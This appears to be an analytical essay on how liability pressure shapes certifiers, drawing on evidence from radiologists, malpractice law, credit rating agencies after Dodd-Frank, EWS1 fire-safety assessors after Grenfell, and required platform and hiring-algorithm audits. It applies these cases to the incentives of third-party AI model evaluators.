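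Three-quarters of the radiologists were concerned about the effect of lawsuits on their mammography work, and 58.5% thought this concern had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended a biopsy. But AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* quotes the researchers as finding "no direct association" between a radiologist's reported concern and actual recall rate.

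The radiologists may have been wrong about what influences them. A radiologist who recalls many women might sincerely blame lawyers for a habit that comes from training or from difficulty reading the images. The survey of neurosurgeons could have the same problem, because it relied entirely on what doctors reported.

Fear of lawsuits might instead have affected nearly all American radiologists. If they had all lowered their cut-off for recalling women by a similar amount, a comparison within the US would find no difference between the more and less worried ones, even if lawsuits had doubled the national recall rate. With only 124 radiologists, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The result counts against the idea that anxious radiologists recall many more women than their colleagues, but it does not explain the gap between countries.

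Radiologists feared lawsuits far more than their recent claims history warranted. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* describes two surveys. In 2002, radiologists put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41%, while 8% reported a claim in the previous five. In 2006, they put it at 35%, while 10% reported a claim in the previous five.

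A legislature can change the chance of a lawsuit without changing what doctors believe about it. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, note that doctors often understand the law incompletely and that their understanding barely reflects real differences in their risk of being sued. Rumours, anecdotes and insurance premiums influence it more.

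Defensive habits can also spread from one doctor to the next. Sage and Underhill describe a cycle in breast cancer care in which gynaecologists refer women to radiologists for mammograms, radiologists refer them to surgeons for biopsies, and surgeons send them back to gynaecologists. Each referral may be reasonable, but it leaves the difficult decision to someone else. An AI evaluator can similarly recommend "further testing" without specifying which test would settle the question or who should run it.

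### Does liability improve care overall?

The broadest evidence comes from Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. They searched for studies published from 1990 to late 2019 that related doctors' legal risk to the quality of their care, and found 37. Most of these studies found no association:

| What the studies measured | Studies | No association | Some evidence of an association |
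|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outcomes in childbirth, such as injuries to babies | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

(Some studies appear in more than one row.) Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

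Counting studies this way has limits, because a study that finds no association may be too small to detect one, and the designs varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results into a single estimate. Still, a large general improvement would be hard to reconcile with this table. Most of these studies measured whether patients did well, however, and few isolated whether doctors detected more disease.

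Sage and Underhill accepted the main conclusion but pointed out that cause and effect may run the other way in many of the studies. Twenty-one of the 37 measured legal risk at least partly by claims or the cost of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims. If the threat of lawsuits also made doctors more careful, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible association.

They also saw lawsuits as a poor signal of negligence, because older research had found that many patients harmed by negligence never sue, while some sue over care that was not negligent. A doctor who believes that lawsuits are random has little reason to take more care, but still has plenty of reason to appear careful. Some of the legal changes in the reviewed studies were also subtle enough that doctors may not have noticed them.

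Lawsuits may still help by showing hospitals what is going wrong on their wards. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* discusses research by Schwartz, who interviewed hospital risk managers and found that claims gave hospitals this information, even though a claim is a weak and often misleading sign of bad care. The managers may have exaggerated how useful this was, since handling claims is their job. But a similar mechanism may have helped the Taiwanese auditors, who missed fewer failing companies after being sued themselves.

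Liability works best when an organisation can act on what it learns. Mello and colleagues favoured making hospitals, instead of individual doctors, primarily responsible for negligence on their premises. A hospital can notice that three doctors made the same mistake with the same machine and change the procedure, whereas each doctor may see only one unlucky case. This is a reason for AI evaluators to share the details of what they missed with each other, though their lawyers will probably advise against it.

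### Changing what the law expects of doctors

Most research on malpractice is about changes in how much a negligent doctor might have to pay, but the law can also change what counts as negligent. Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, compared the two kinds of change and found that changing what counts as negligent mattered more.

American courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors customarily do. Many states used to compare doctors only with others in the same area, which protected poor care wherever it was normal. Most of these states later switched to a national standard, about 16 of them between 1977 and 2005, the period Frakes and Jena studied.

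The switch raised the legal standard for doctors in states with unusually high rates of injuries to mothers during childbirth, who were now expected to match better practice elsewhere. It arguably lowered the standard in states where those rates were unusually low. Frakes and Jena could therefore study the effects of raising and lowering the standard separately. They also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a negligent doctor has to pay without changing the definition of negligence.

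The table gives their basic estimates. Every measure counts something bad, so a negative number means that care improved.

| Measure | National standard, states with poor care | National standard, states with good care | Cap on damages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions, such as heart attacks | −7.3% | +5.3% | +0.8% |
| Avoidable hospital stays, such as for a ruptured appendix | −42.0% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
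| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −32.7% | +5.1% | −7.5% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −33.2% | +11.6% | −4.8% |

(Frakes and Jena quote the largest improvement as 54.5%. That is a logarithmic change, which the table gives as an ordinary percentage.)

Care improved substantially where the legal standard rose. For injuries to mothers, the change closed roughly half of the initial gap with the national average. Where the standard fell, the changes in care were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero, so doctors who already gave good care seem to have continued to do so.

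Caps on damages had little effect, and certainly no large harmful one. Frakes and Jena compare the caps to reducing speeding fines without changing the speed limit. If the law expects doctors to do only what they already do, a smaller penalty gives them little reason to change. Doctors are also insured, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own claims record. The caps may also have barely reduced the threat of lawsuits, since earlier studies disagreed about whether they made lawsuits less common.

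The improvements in poor-performing states are somewhat uncertain, because states with unusually bad results tend to move back toward the average whatever the law does. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the gains appeared only after the switch. But when they allowed each state its own long-term trend, the results for deaths and for injuries to mothers were no longer statistically significant, though the results for avoidable hospital stays and complications held up. Cancer screening also rose where standards became more demanding, but that finding is based on only one or two states.

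The published version, *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (2016), is more cautious than the draft. Its abstract says only that quality "may improve" when the law holds doctors to a higher standard. That wording seems about right, because the estimates are too large to ignore but come from too few legal changes to treat as precise.

They contradict the review by Mello and colleagues less than they first seem to. Sage and Underhill noted that the review pooled different kinds of legal risk, from insurance premiums to changes in state law, which could hide an effect confined to one kind. Frakes worked on both papers, and the review's conclusion covered only liability in its current form.

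A demanding standard may also be harder to satisfy with self-protection, because cautious wording in a patient's notes won't prevent a ruptured appendix. Higher damages give a worried doctor a reason to avoid lawsuits, for example by ordering another scan. With a standard based on better practice elsewhere, the doctor can see what to change.

The national standard was still based on custom, however. If it helped, it was because doctors elsewhere were already giving better care, and courts could hold other doctors to the same level of care. AI evaluation has no obvious region of better practice to copy. If most evaluators test a model for a few weeks through an API, a court that asks only what is customary will find that a few weeks is enough.

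## Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank and fire-safety certificates after Grenfell

A legislature can demand more than is customary. In 2010 the US Congress tried to improve the work of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, by making it easier to sue an agency that had not investigated properly. British fire-safety assessors also faced much greater legal risk after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, but the pressure on them came mostly through insurers.

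### What Congress changed for rating agencies

Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade bonds on a scale that runs from AAA down to D, for default. A rating of BBB− or better is "investment grade" and anything lower is "speculative grade". The borrower pays for its own rating, which gives the agency a reason to be lenient. Before the financial crisis, agencies gave AAA ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, notes that over two years the agencies downgraded 90% of one type of these securities issued with AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007, and that 80% fell to speculative grade.

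Rating agencies used to defeat most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the US constitution protects as free speech. Investors had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, investors in securities cases needed to show only that the agency "knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation". The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies. Another provision made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in offering documents, so they refused to let issuers quote them. The SEC then waived the rule requiring ratings disclosure for asset-backed securities so that sales could continue (*Ford Motor Credit Company LLC*, 2010).

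The rule on investigations looks well designed to encourage testing, because an agency that investigates properly has a good defense against a lawsuit. But an agency can also protect itself by giving lower ratings. It risks a lawsuit if a company it rated investment grade defaults, while nobody is likely to sue over a low rating for a company that survives.

### Lower ratings that moved prices less

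Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether agencies became more accurate or only more cautious. They collected 26,625 rating announcements for US corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, of which 8,019 came after the Act. They left out financial companies and compared ratings before and after the Act, adjusting for each company's size, debts, profits and share-price swings.

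After the Act, the odds that a bond had a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative-grade rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. For an average bond, the chance of a false warning rose by about 14 percentage points.

Dimitrov and colleagues also looked at how prices moved when an agency announced a downgrade, which shows whether investors learned anything from it. Suppose an agency finds serious hidden problems at ten companies and downgrades them, and each company's bonds fall by 2%. The next year it finds another ten, but it is also worried about lawsuits, so it downgrades ten more companies without having learned anything new about them. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so the bonds of all twenty fall by about 1%. Better analysis would make prices move more, because investors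 would learn more from each downgrade. Lower ratings combined with smaller price moves therefore look like hedging.

The table gives the average price change around a downgrade.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bonds, whole sample | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Bonds, industries where Fitch was weak | −1.49% | −0.40% |
| Bonds, other industries | −0.87% | −0.90% |
| Shares, whole sample | −2.46% | −1.25% |
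| Shares, industries where Fitch was weak | −3.89% | −0.91% |
| Shares, other industries | −2.14% | −1.47% |

The rows about Fitch cover only ratings by Moody's and S&P. Earlier research found that these two agencies guard their reputations more closely where Fitch gives them less competition, because they have more future business to lose. In the quarter of the sample where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a speculative-grade rating more than doubled after the Act. In the rest of the sample, they did not change significantly. Legal pressure seems to have worked largely through the agencies' concern for their reputations, which fits Power's view of defensive reporting. A lawsuit can embarrass an agency even if the agency wins, since the plaintiffs get to read its internal documents.

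Price reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. If the agencies had been analysing companies more carefully in general, their upgrades should have become more informative too.

The finding on false warnings is weaker than it sounds. Defaults are rare, so nearly every speculative-grade rating counts as a false warning, even though a BB rating doesn't mean the company is expected to default within a year. The sample also had no investment-grade bonds that defaulted within a year, so the study can't show whether more caution would have reduced missed defaults.

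The results also depend entirely on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, the average rating improved after the Act, from about BB+ to about BBB−, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of ratings to 39.2%. Companies had recovered from the crisis, and Dimitrov and colleagues argue that the companies' ratings should have improved more than they did.

Smaller downgrades are a simpler explanation for part of the change in price reactions. Agencies cut a bond's rating by an average of 1.41 steps per downgrade before the Act and 1.17 after it. If prices move in proportion to the size of a downgrade, this would explain nearly half of the change for bonds and about a quarter for shares. The median bond fell by 0.25% on a downgrade both before and after the Act, so the average fall changed because large falls became smaller or less common.

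### Rival explanations

Congress passed the Act during an economic recovery, and agencies may become stricter after any recession. Dimitrov and colleagues checked this by repeating their tests around the 2001 recession. Ratings became stricter then too, and false warnings rose, but share prices reacted to downgrades much as before. Stricter ratings are therefore weak evidence of the law's effect, and the argument for hedging depends mainly on how share prices reacted to downgrades after the Act.

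The price evidence depends on which period before the Act is used for comparison. The "before" period in Dimitrov and colleagues' study includes the crisis, when bad news of any kind lowered bond prices unusually sharply. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, separated the crisis from the years before it and found that a downgrade of a non-financial company lowered its bond prices by an average of 0.70% before the crisis and 1.10% after the Act. If investors learned more from downgrades after the Act than before the crisis, it is hard to argue that the Act made downgrades less informative.

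For banks and other financial companies, however, the average fall shrank from 0.45% before the crisis to 0.24% after the Act. Jankowitsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of information, because banks are harder to analyse. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a certifier under legal pressure tests more when testing is cheap and hedges when it is expensive. An AI model is surely closer to a bank than to a non-financial company in how hard it is to analyse.

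deHaan disputes the claim that accuracy fell. In a study of corporate ratings from 2004 to 2013, the share of defaulting bonds that had been investment grade a year earlier dropped from 27.1% before July 2007 to zero during and after the crisis. False warnings also became less common after the crisis. That passes the test for better detection. But the misses disappeared three years before the Act, so liability under Dodd-Frank can't have caused that. The agencies may have learned from a public humiliation, as the Taiwanese audit partners seem to have learned from being sued. The 27.1% may also exaggerate how often agencies used to miss failing companies, because deHaan counted each agency's rating of each bond separately, and one large company can have many bonds.

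On this account, prices reacted less to downgrades because investors had lost trust in the agencies. After the crisis, lenders used ratings less to set loan terms, and the decline was smaller for Fitch, which had played a smaller part in the mortgage disaster. But lost trust doesn't explain the table very well, because it should have weakened the reaction to Moody's and S&P in every industry, and bond prices reacted less only in industries where Fitch was weak.

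The Act may also have reduced what the agencies knew. US companies are barred from giving important private information to selected outsiders, and Dodd-Frank ended the rating agencies' exemption from this rule. With less inside information, an agency's downgrades would contain less new information even if it worked as hard as before. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017), the agencies expected the change to have little effect.

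Other research found improvements that the Act may have caused. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) reports that agencies waited for more quarters of good accounts before they upgraded a company. The companies they upgraded were less likely to default or lose the higher rating. The Act had little effect on downgrades. A stricter cut-off could make upgrades more reliable without better analysis, but sound companies would wait longer for the rating they deserved.

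Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants*, found that after the Act, ratings followed companies' published figures more closely and, partly for that reason, predicted defaults better. An agency can defend a rating based on published figures more easily than one based on an analyst's hunch, and in this case the method that was easier to defend was also more accurate. That might not be true for AI evaluators, because a benchmark score that is easy to defend in court may measure the wrong skill.

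Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that agencies became stricter. deHaan also found lower ratings for similar companies in four of six tests. The evidence that ratings of ordinary companies became less informative is much weaker. The Act is also a poor test of strong liability, since its new rule on lawsuits had fallen short of expectations, according to Guo's law journal note on the reform.

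Stricter ratings can hurt companies even if they are no less accurate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating. They suggest that the low-rated companies did so because they feared another downgrade.

Meanwhile the agencies stayed lenient where a downgrade would have hurt a paying client. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, so that a downgrade can cost the agency's client money. A one-standard-deviation rise in that cost made a downgrade about 26% less likely in any given quarter, and the effect was larger for the most profitable clients. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and it did not weaken even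 after S&P and Moody's reached settlements with the US government over their mortgage ratings, which cost S&P $1.4 billion. An agency can evidently become stricter on average and still spare its best customers, so more cautious reports from AI evaluators would not prove that the evaluators had become independent of developers.

### Who would sign an EWS1 form

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people after spreading through the building's combustible outer cladding. Mortgage lenders then wanted to know what was in the walls of other blocks before lending on the flats. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, published the EWS1 form in December 2019 to answer that question, according to its *How can EWS training help surveyors obtain PII?* An expert examines the outer wall and certifies whether it may contain combustible material and whether it may need work.

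FIA's *Professional indemnity insurance scheme launched for EWS1 assessors* (2022) stresses that the EWS1 form exists to help value flats and is neither a legal requirement nor an assessment of whether the building is safe to live in. But people who owned flats in affected blocks often could not sell or remortgage without one, so the assessor's signature mattered far more than the form's official status suggests.

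Assessors are supposed to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays if a client or lender sues over bad work. Insurers feared cladding claims. *EWS1 Form*, an alert from the insurance broker Griffiths & Armour, warned that underwriters were starting to limit exposures they considered potentially unsustainable. Designing Buildings' *Fire safety exclusions* reports that some policies excluded every claim with any connection to how a building would behave in a fire. An assessor with such a policy would have no cover for the risk that the EWS1 form addressed.

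Ordinary professional indemnity insurance made this worse, because it usually covers claims that arrive while the policy is in force, regardless of when the assessor did the work. An assessor with full cover might sign a form and find at the next renewal that the insurer had excluded fire safety. A lender could still sue over the form years later.

An invented example shows why many assessors preferred not to sign. Suppose an assessor charges £8,000 to examine a block whose cladding would cost £4m to replace. If the assessor has a one in 500 chance of having to pay that £4m because of a mistake, the expected loss is £8,000, the whole fee. A small firm could not pay £4m, but its owners might lose the business.

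According to RICS, the whole of the UK had only about 300 qualified assessors. As late as July 2022, the trade body FIA's notice *Government-backed PII scheme for EWS-1 assessors* (2022) described a significant shortage of insurers willing to cover these assessments. The most common defensive response was therefore probably to refuse the work, which left flat owners with no report.

### How cautiously assessors graded

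The assessors who did sign had an incentive to ask for work on the wall. A lender could sue them for passing a dangerous wall, while the cost of condemning a safe one fell mainly on the building's owner and residents, who often had no contract with the assessor. In an example from the architectural technologists' institute CIAT, a claim could begin when a lender relies on a form in the first year and a new survey in the seventh year concludes that the original rating was wrong.

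Officials plainly thought there was too much caution. Lord Greenhalgh, then the building safety minister, said government insurance would help assessors "take a more proportionate approach" (Fire Safety Matters, *New PII scheme for EWS 1 assessors outlined*). RICS likewise expected the insurance to give assessors the confidence to carry out proportionate surveys. The government also blamed lenders for being too cautious.

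These remarks are weak evidence of hedging, because both bodies wanted to get flats selling again and neither remark measures how many walls assessors had failed unnecessarily. Some of the caution was certainly justified, since Grenfell had shown how dangerous combustible cladding could be and inspectors found it on many other blocks. An assessor may need to take samples from a wall and have them tested, according to Designing Buildings' *External Fire Review Form EWS1*. If nobody knew what was behind the outer panels, refusing to pass the wall was an honest response to poor evidence.

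Assessors were being defensive when they knew enough to conclude that the risk was low but asked for remedial work anyway. An assessor worried about a lawsuit might give the same grade to a low building with good escape routes and a small amount of combustible material as to a tower with combustible panels running its full height, even though the risk in the low building is much lower.

### A better method and state-backed insurance

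The government first tried to reduce the number of forms by saying in July 2021 that only buildings over 18 metres should need one. Designing Buildings warned, however, that forms might still be requested for lower buildings in the meantime. The government's insurance scheme later covered buildings from 11 metres up.

PAS 9980, a method the British Standards Institution published in 2022, dealt with the grading itself. Assessors using it judge how far a fire could spread over the particular wall and what that would mean for the people inside, so a wall does not fail merely because it contains something combustible. The method also gave careful assessors a defence, since a court could compare their work with a published standard. AI evaluators still lack a published method of this kind.

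The insurance scheme took longer. Ministers announced it in February 2021 and launched it in September 2022. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2022), the state had to accept unlimited liability, and government actuaries expected losses of about £100m. The government also spent nearly £700,000 on training more assessors.

The policies fixed the problem with annual renewals because each covered an assessor's work on one building for 15 years, and no insurer could withdraw it after the assessor had signed. Such cover can make people careless as well as confident. MHCLG's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* (2025), a statement by the UK housing ministry, describes two safeguards against this. Only accredited professionals could buy the insurance, and their completed assessments were subject to audits against PAS 9980.

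Few assessors used the scheme. It took 19 months to set up and was meant to run for five years, but it closed in October 2023 after 13 months. The government could now lose at most £70m on the policies it sold, less than the loss it originally expected. Premiums were supposed to cover the whole cost, but they won't if large claims arrive, which could happen until 2038.

MHCLG attributes the low sales to private insurers returning with competitive prices and wider cover, and to lenders beginning to accept other documents. The promise of state insurance may have helped bring insurers back, though they might have returned without it. The ministry judged the scheme by whether assessors could buy insurance. It did not report whether insured assessors passed more walls, or whether the audits found that they had passed walls wrongly, so the scheme's effect on hedging is unknown.

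The episode suggests that insurers can decide who evaluates AI models before any court has ruled. If insurers excluded claims over harm caused by AI, competent evaluators might stop testing the most capable models. A government that waited for this to happen could need more than a year to arrange a replacement.

### Checking a grade when nothing has gone wrong

Researchers have unusually good data for judging credit ratings, because companies default every year and anyone can look up how an agency rated them beforehand. Yet even when they use much the same data, they disagree about whether Dodd-Frank made ratings better or worse, partly because investment-grade companies so rarely default within a year.

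Fires are a much worse guide to the quality of an EWS1 form. A dangerous wall can stand for fifty years without catching fire, and if the owner replaces the cladding, nobody finds out whether it would have burned. Counting fires would make almost any assessor look good, including one who passed every wall without inspecting it.

A second assessor can still check the facts behind the grade by opening the wall to see what it is made of. This may show that the first assessor missed combustible insulation, or that a wall due for expensive work was sound. Assessors must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but PAS 9980 at least gives them the same questions to answer.

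Only half of that check is possible for an AI evaluator's work. If the developer keeps the old version of a model, a second evaluator with more time may get it to do something the first could not, which would prove a reassuring report wrong. A warning about what a model might be able to do is much harder to disprove, because another failed attempt could just mean that the second evaluator didn't try hard enough. Retesting would therefore expose far more misses than false alarms, which gives an evaluator worried about liability another reason to warn.

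## Required audits of online platforms and hiring algorithms

The EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144 require companies to buy audits of their digital systems, whereas no law required a building to have an EWS1 form. The first covers the largest online platforms, and the second covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire. Audits under both laws have left out a great deal, and fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason.

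### What EU law asks of a platform's auditor

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. An outside auditor checks every year whether they have complied.

In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the Act's timetable, an auditor should finish the first report on ChatGPT by about the end of 2027. That audit will assess legal compliance, which is different from evaluating dangerous capabilities.

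The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which on paper leave little room for defensive auditing. The audit must cover every duty and give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two standard levels. The Commission said it chose this level to make the analysis as rigorous and deep as possible. The platform and the auditor must attach their contract to the report so that readers can see what they agreed. The platform must also give the auditor access to its data, staff and testing environments and may not influence the auditor's methods, rights that few AI evaluators have.

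For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The comments are supposed to cover side issues, such as how the platform keeps its records, not whether it complied.

The weak point of these audits is that auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform itself uses to monitor compliance. Suppose a platform aims to review reports of illegal content within ten days, and does so. An auditor who accepts that this meets the platform's duty but thinks ten days is too slow is meant to give the opinion "positive with comments". AI evaluators face a similar problem when they test a model against a threshold that its developer wrote.

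The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, but must first check the auditor's independence and expertise. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accountancy firms, did 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

### Harsher on clear duties than on vague ones

All but one of the 19 reports from the first audits, published in 2024, contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by KPMG staff.

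The auditors were much easier to satisfy on the Act's core duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert read all 19 reports and found that only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative conclusion on them. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched each risk with a countermeasure, but they seldom judged whether the assessment was any good.

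The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact", but it sets no threshold for that. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do an assessment, rather than arguing that a particular recent feature needed one. That advice is hard to fault and commits the auditors to very little. An AI evaluator could do the same by checking that a developer has a policy on when to test for bioweapons risk, without running any tests.

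Some of this comes from the format of a financial audit. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a report in which Google's management lists the duties it believes it has met and those it considers not applicable, and the accountants' report follows. The second audit of X, which X (2025) published, defines its subject as the "systems and processes" that X uses to comply. The auditor's procedures did not cover X's separate implementation report, in which a platform explains how it has responded to an audit. This omission was reasonable and the audit report discloses it, but readers have to take X's word for what the implementation report says.

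Temu and XNXX.com were both due to publish their first audits in 2025 but had not done so by December of that year, according to KPMG (2026).

### Auditors who gave no conclusion

Auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk for four of the first 19 platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), meaning that they declined to reach a conclusion. The Commission was already investigating all four over their systemic-risk duties. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors not to give a conclusion in many such cases. Albert cites Daniel Holznagel's argument that these disclaimers have a doubtful legal basis, but the Commission had not formally objected to them by the end of 2025.

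The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks the real reason is liability, because an auditor who gives a clear opinion could face a legal or professional challenge if the Commission later disagrees.

The stated reason is a fair one for withholding a positive conclusion, since the Commission's files might contain proof that the platform broke the rules. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a negative one. X told its first auditor, FTI Consulting, that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. FTI did not need the Commission's files to report this. A 1962 standard stopped company auditors from withholding negative opinions, and platform audits could use a similar rule.

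FTI did not follow the industry group's position and gave conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties, some of them negative, during an open investigation. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X limits the reach of borderline posts instead of removing them, and FTI criticised it for treating this policy purely as a safeguard when leaving the posts up could also create risks. FTI gave no conclusion on one narrower duty, to keep the documents behind the risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had kept them. This was an honest non-conclusion because FTI had looked for the evidence and explained what was missing.

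X refused to act on the recommendations, citing the investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. AliExpress was the only other platform of the 19 to change auditors between the first two rounds.

Auditors can keep a client after a critical report. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most platforms now compare themselves with those guidelines, so auditors have a firmer basis for judging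 this duty than in the first round.

### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's law is much narrower. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit and publish the results. The audit compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races.

The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

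If a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women are scored, and 520 men and 480 women are in the top half, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.92, which looks healthy. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and those are 65 men and 35 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54, and an auditor can follow the law exactly without detecting this.

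The definition of a hiring tool excludes even more. The law covers software that replaces or "substantially assists" human decisions, and the city's rules limit this to cases where the software's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues studied 46 public comments on the city's draft rules. They found that civil society groups often wanted the "substantially assist" test removed, while industry wanted to keep it, and the test stayed. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

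### Few audits and flattering results

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In late 2023 they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the software.

Some of the other 373 employers probably use no such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition, so they did not necessarily break the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell exempt employers from those hiding a bad result.

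Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer has a sound legal reason to withhold an unfavorable audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal regulator bring a much larger discrimination case. The law gives employers no protection from such cases if they publish. So the employer's liability, not the auditor's, reduced what the public learned, and the missing reports may have been thorough. Developers could have the same reason to keep an AI evaluator's report private.

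Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) later collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, 53% of which had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result conflicts less with Wright and colleagues' than it seems to, because an audit includes many ratios. The nine low ratios that Wright and colleagues found could have come from as many as nine of their 13 distinct reports.

Missing data made even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues applied this deliberately extreme assumption to the published audits and found that 70% of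 the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law lets an auditor use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are about equal across groups, so such an audit would probably give a good result for any tool. Employers may also pool their data with other companies using the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data.

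### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues invited 42 people to interviews and spoke to 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of those interviewed liked the aim of the law but thought the law did not work well as a way of auditing.

Lack of access to data was a common complaint. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor often holds the data and may not want to share it. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what they needed for the audit. Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex. One of them assumed an even gender split, although the city's rules prohibit guessing.

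The auditors also had few standards to work from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law lets auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's data "that would give stellar results", though no interviewed auditor admitted doing so. Another organisation borrowed its methods from general assurance standards written by accountants.

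Some firms that worked on these audits refused to call themselves auditors. They said that auditors should not advise the companies they check, and that they wanted to give advice, which paid better than a yearly audit. Refusing the title could look like a way to avoid an auditor's legal duties, but that was not the reason they gave.

The city did little to make up for these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

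### Which causes can be told apart

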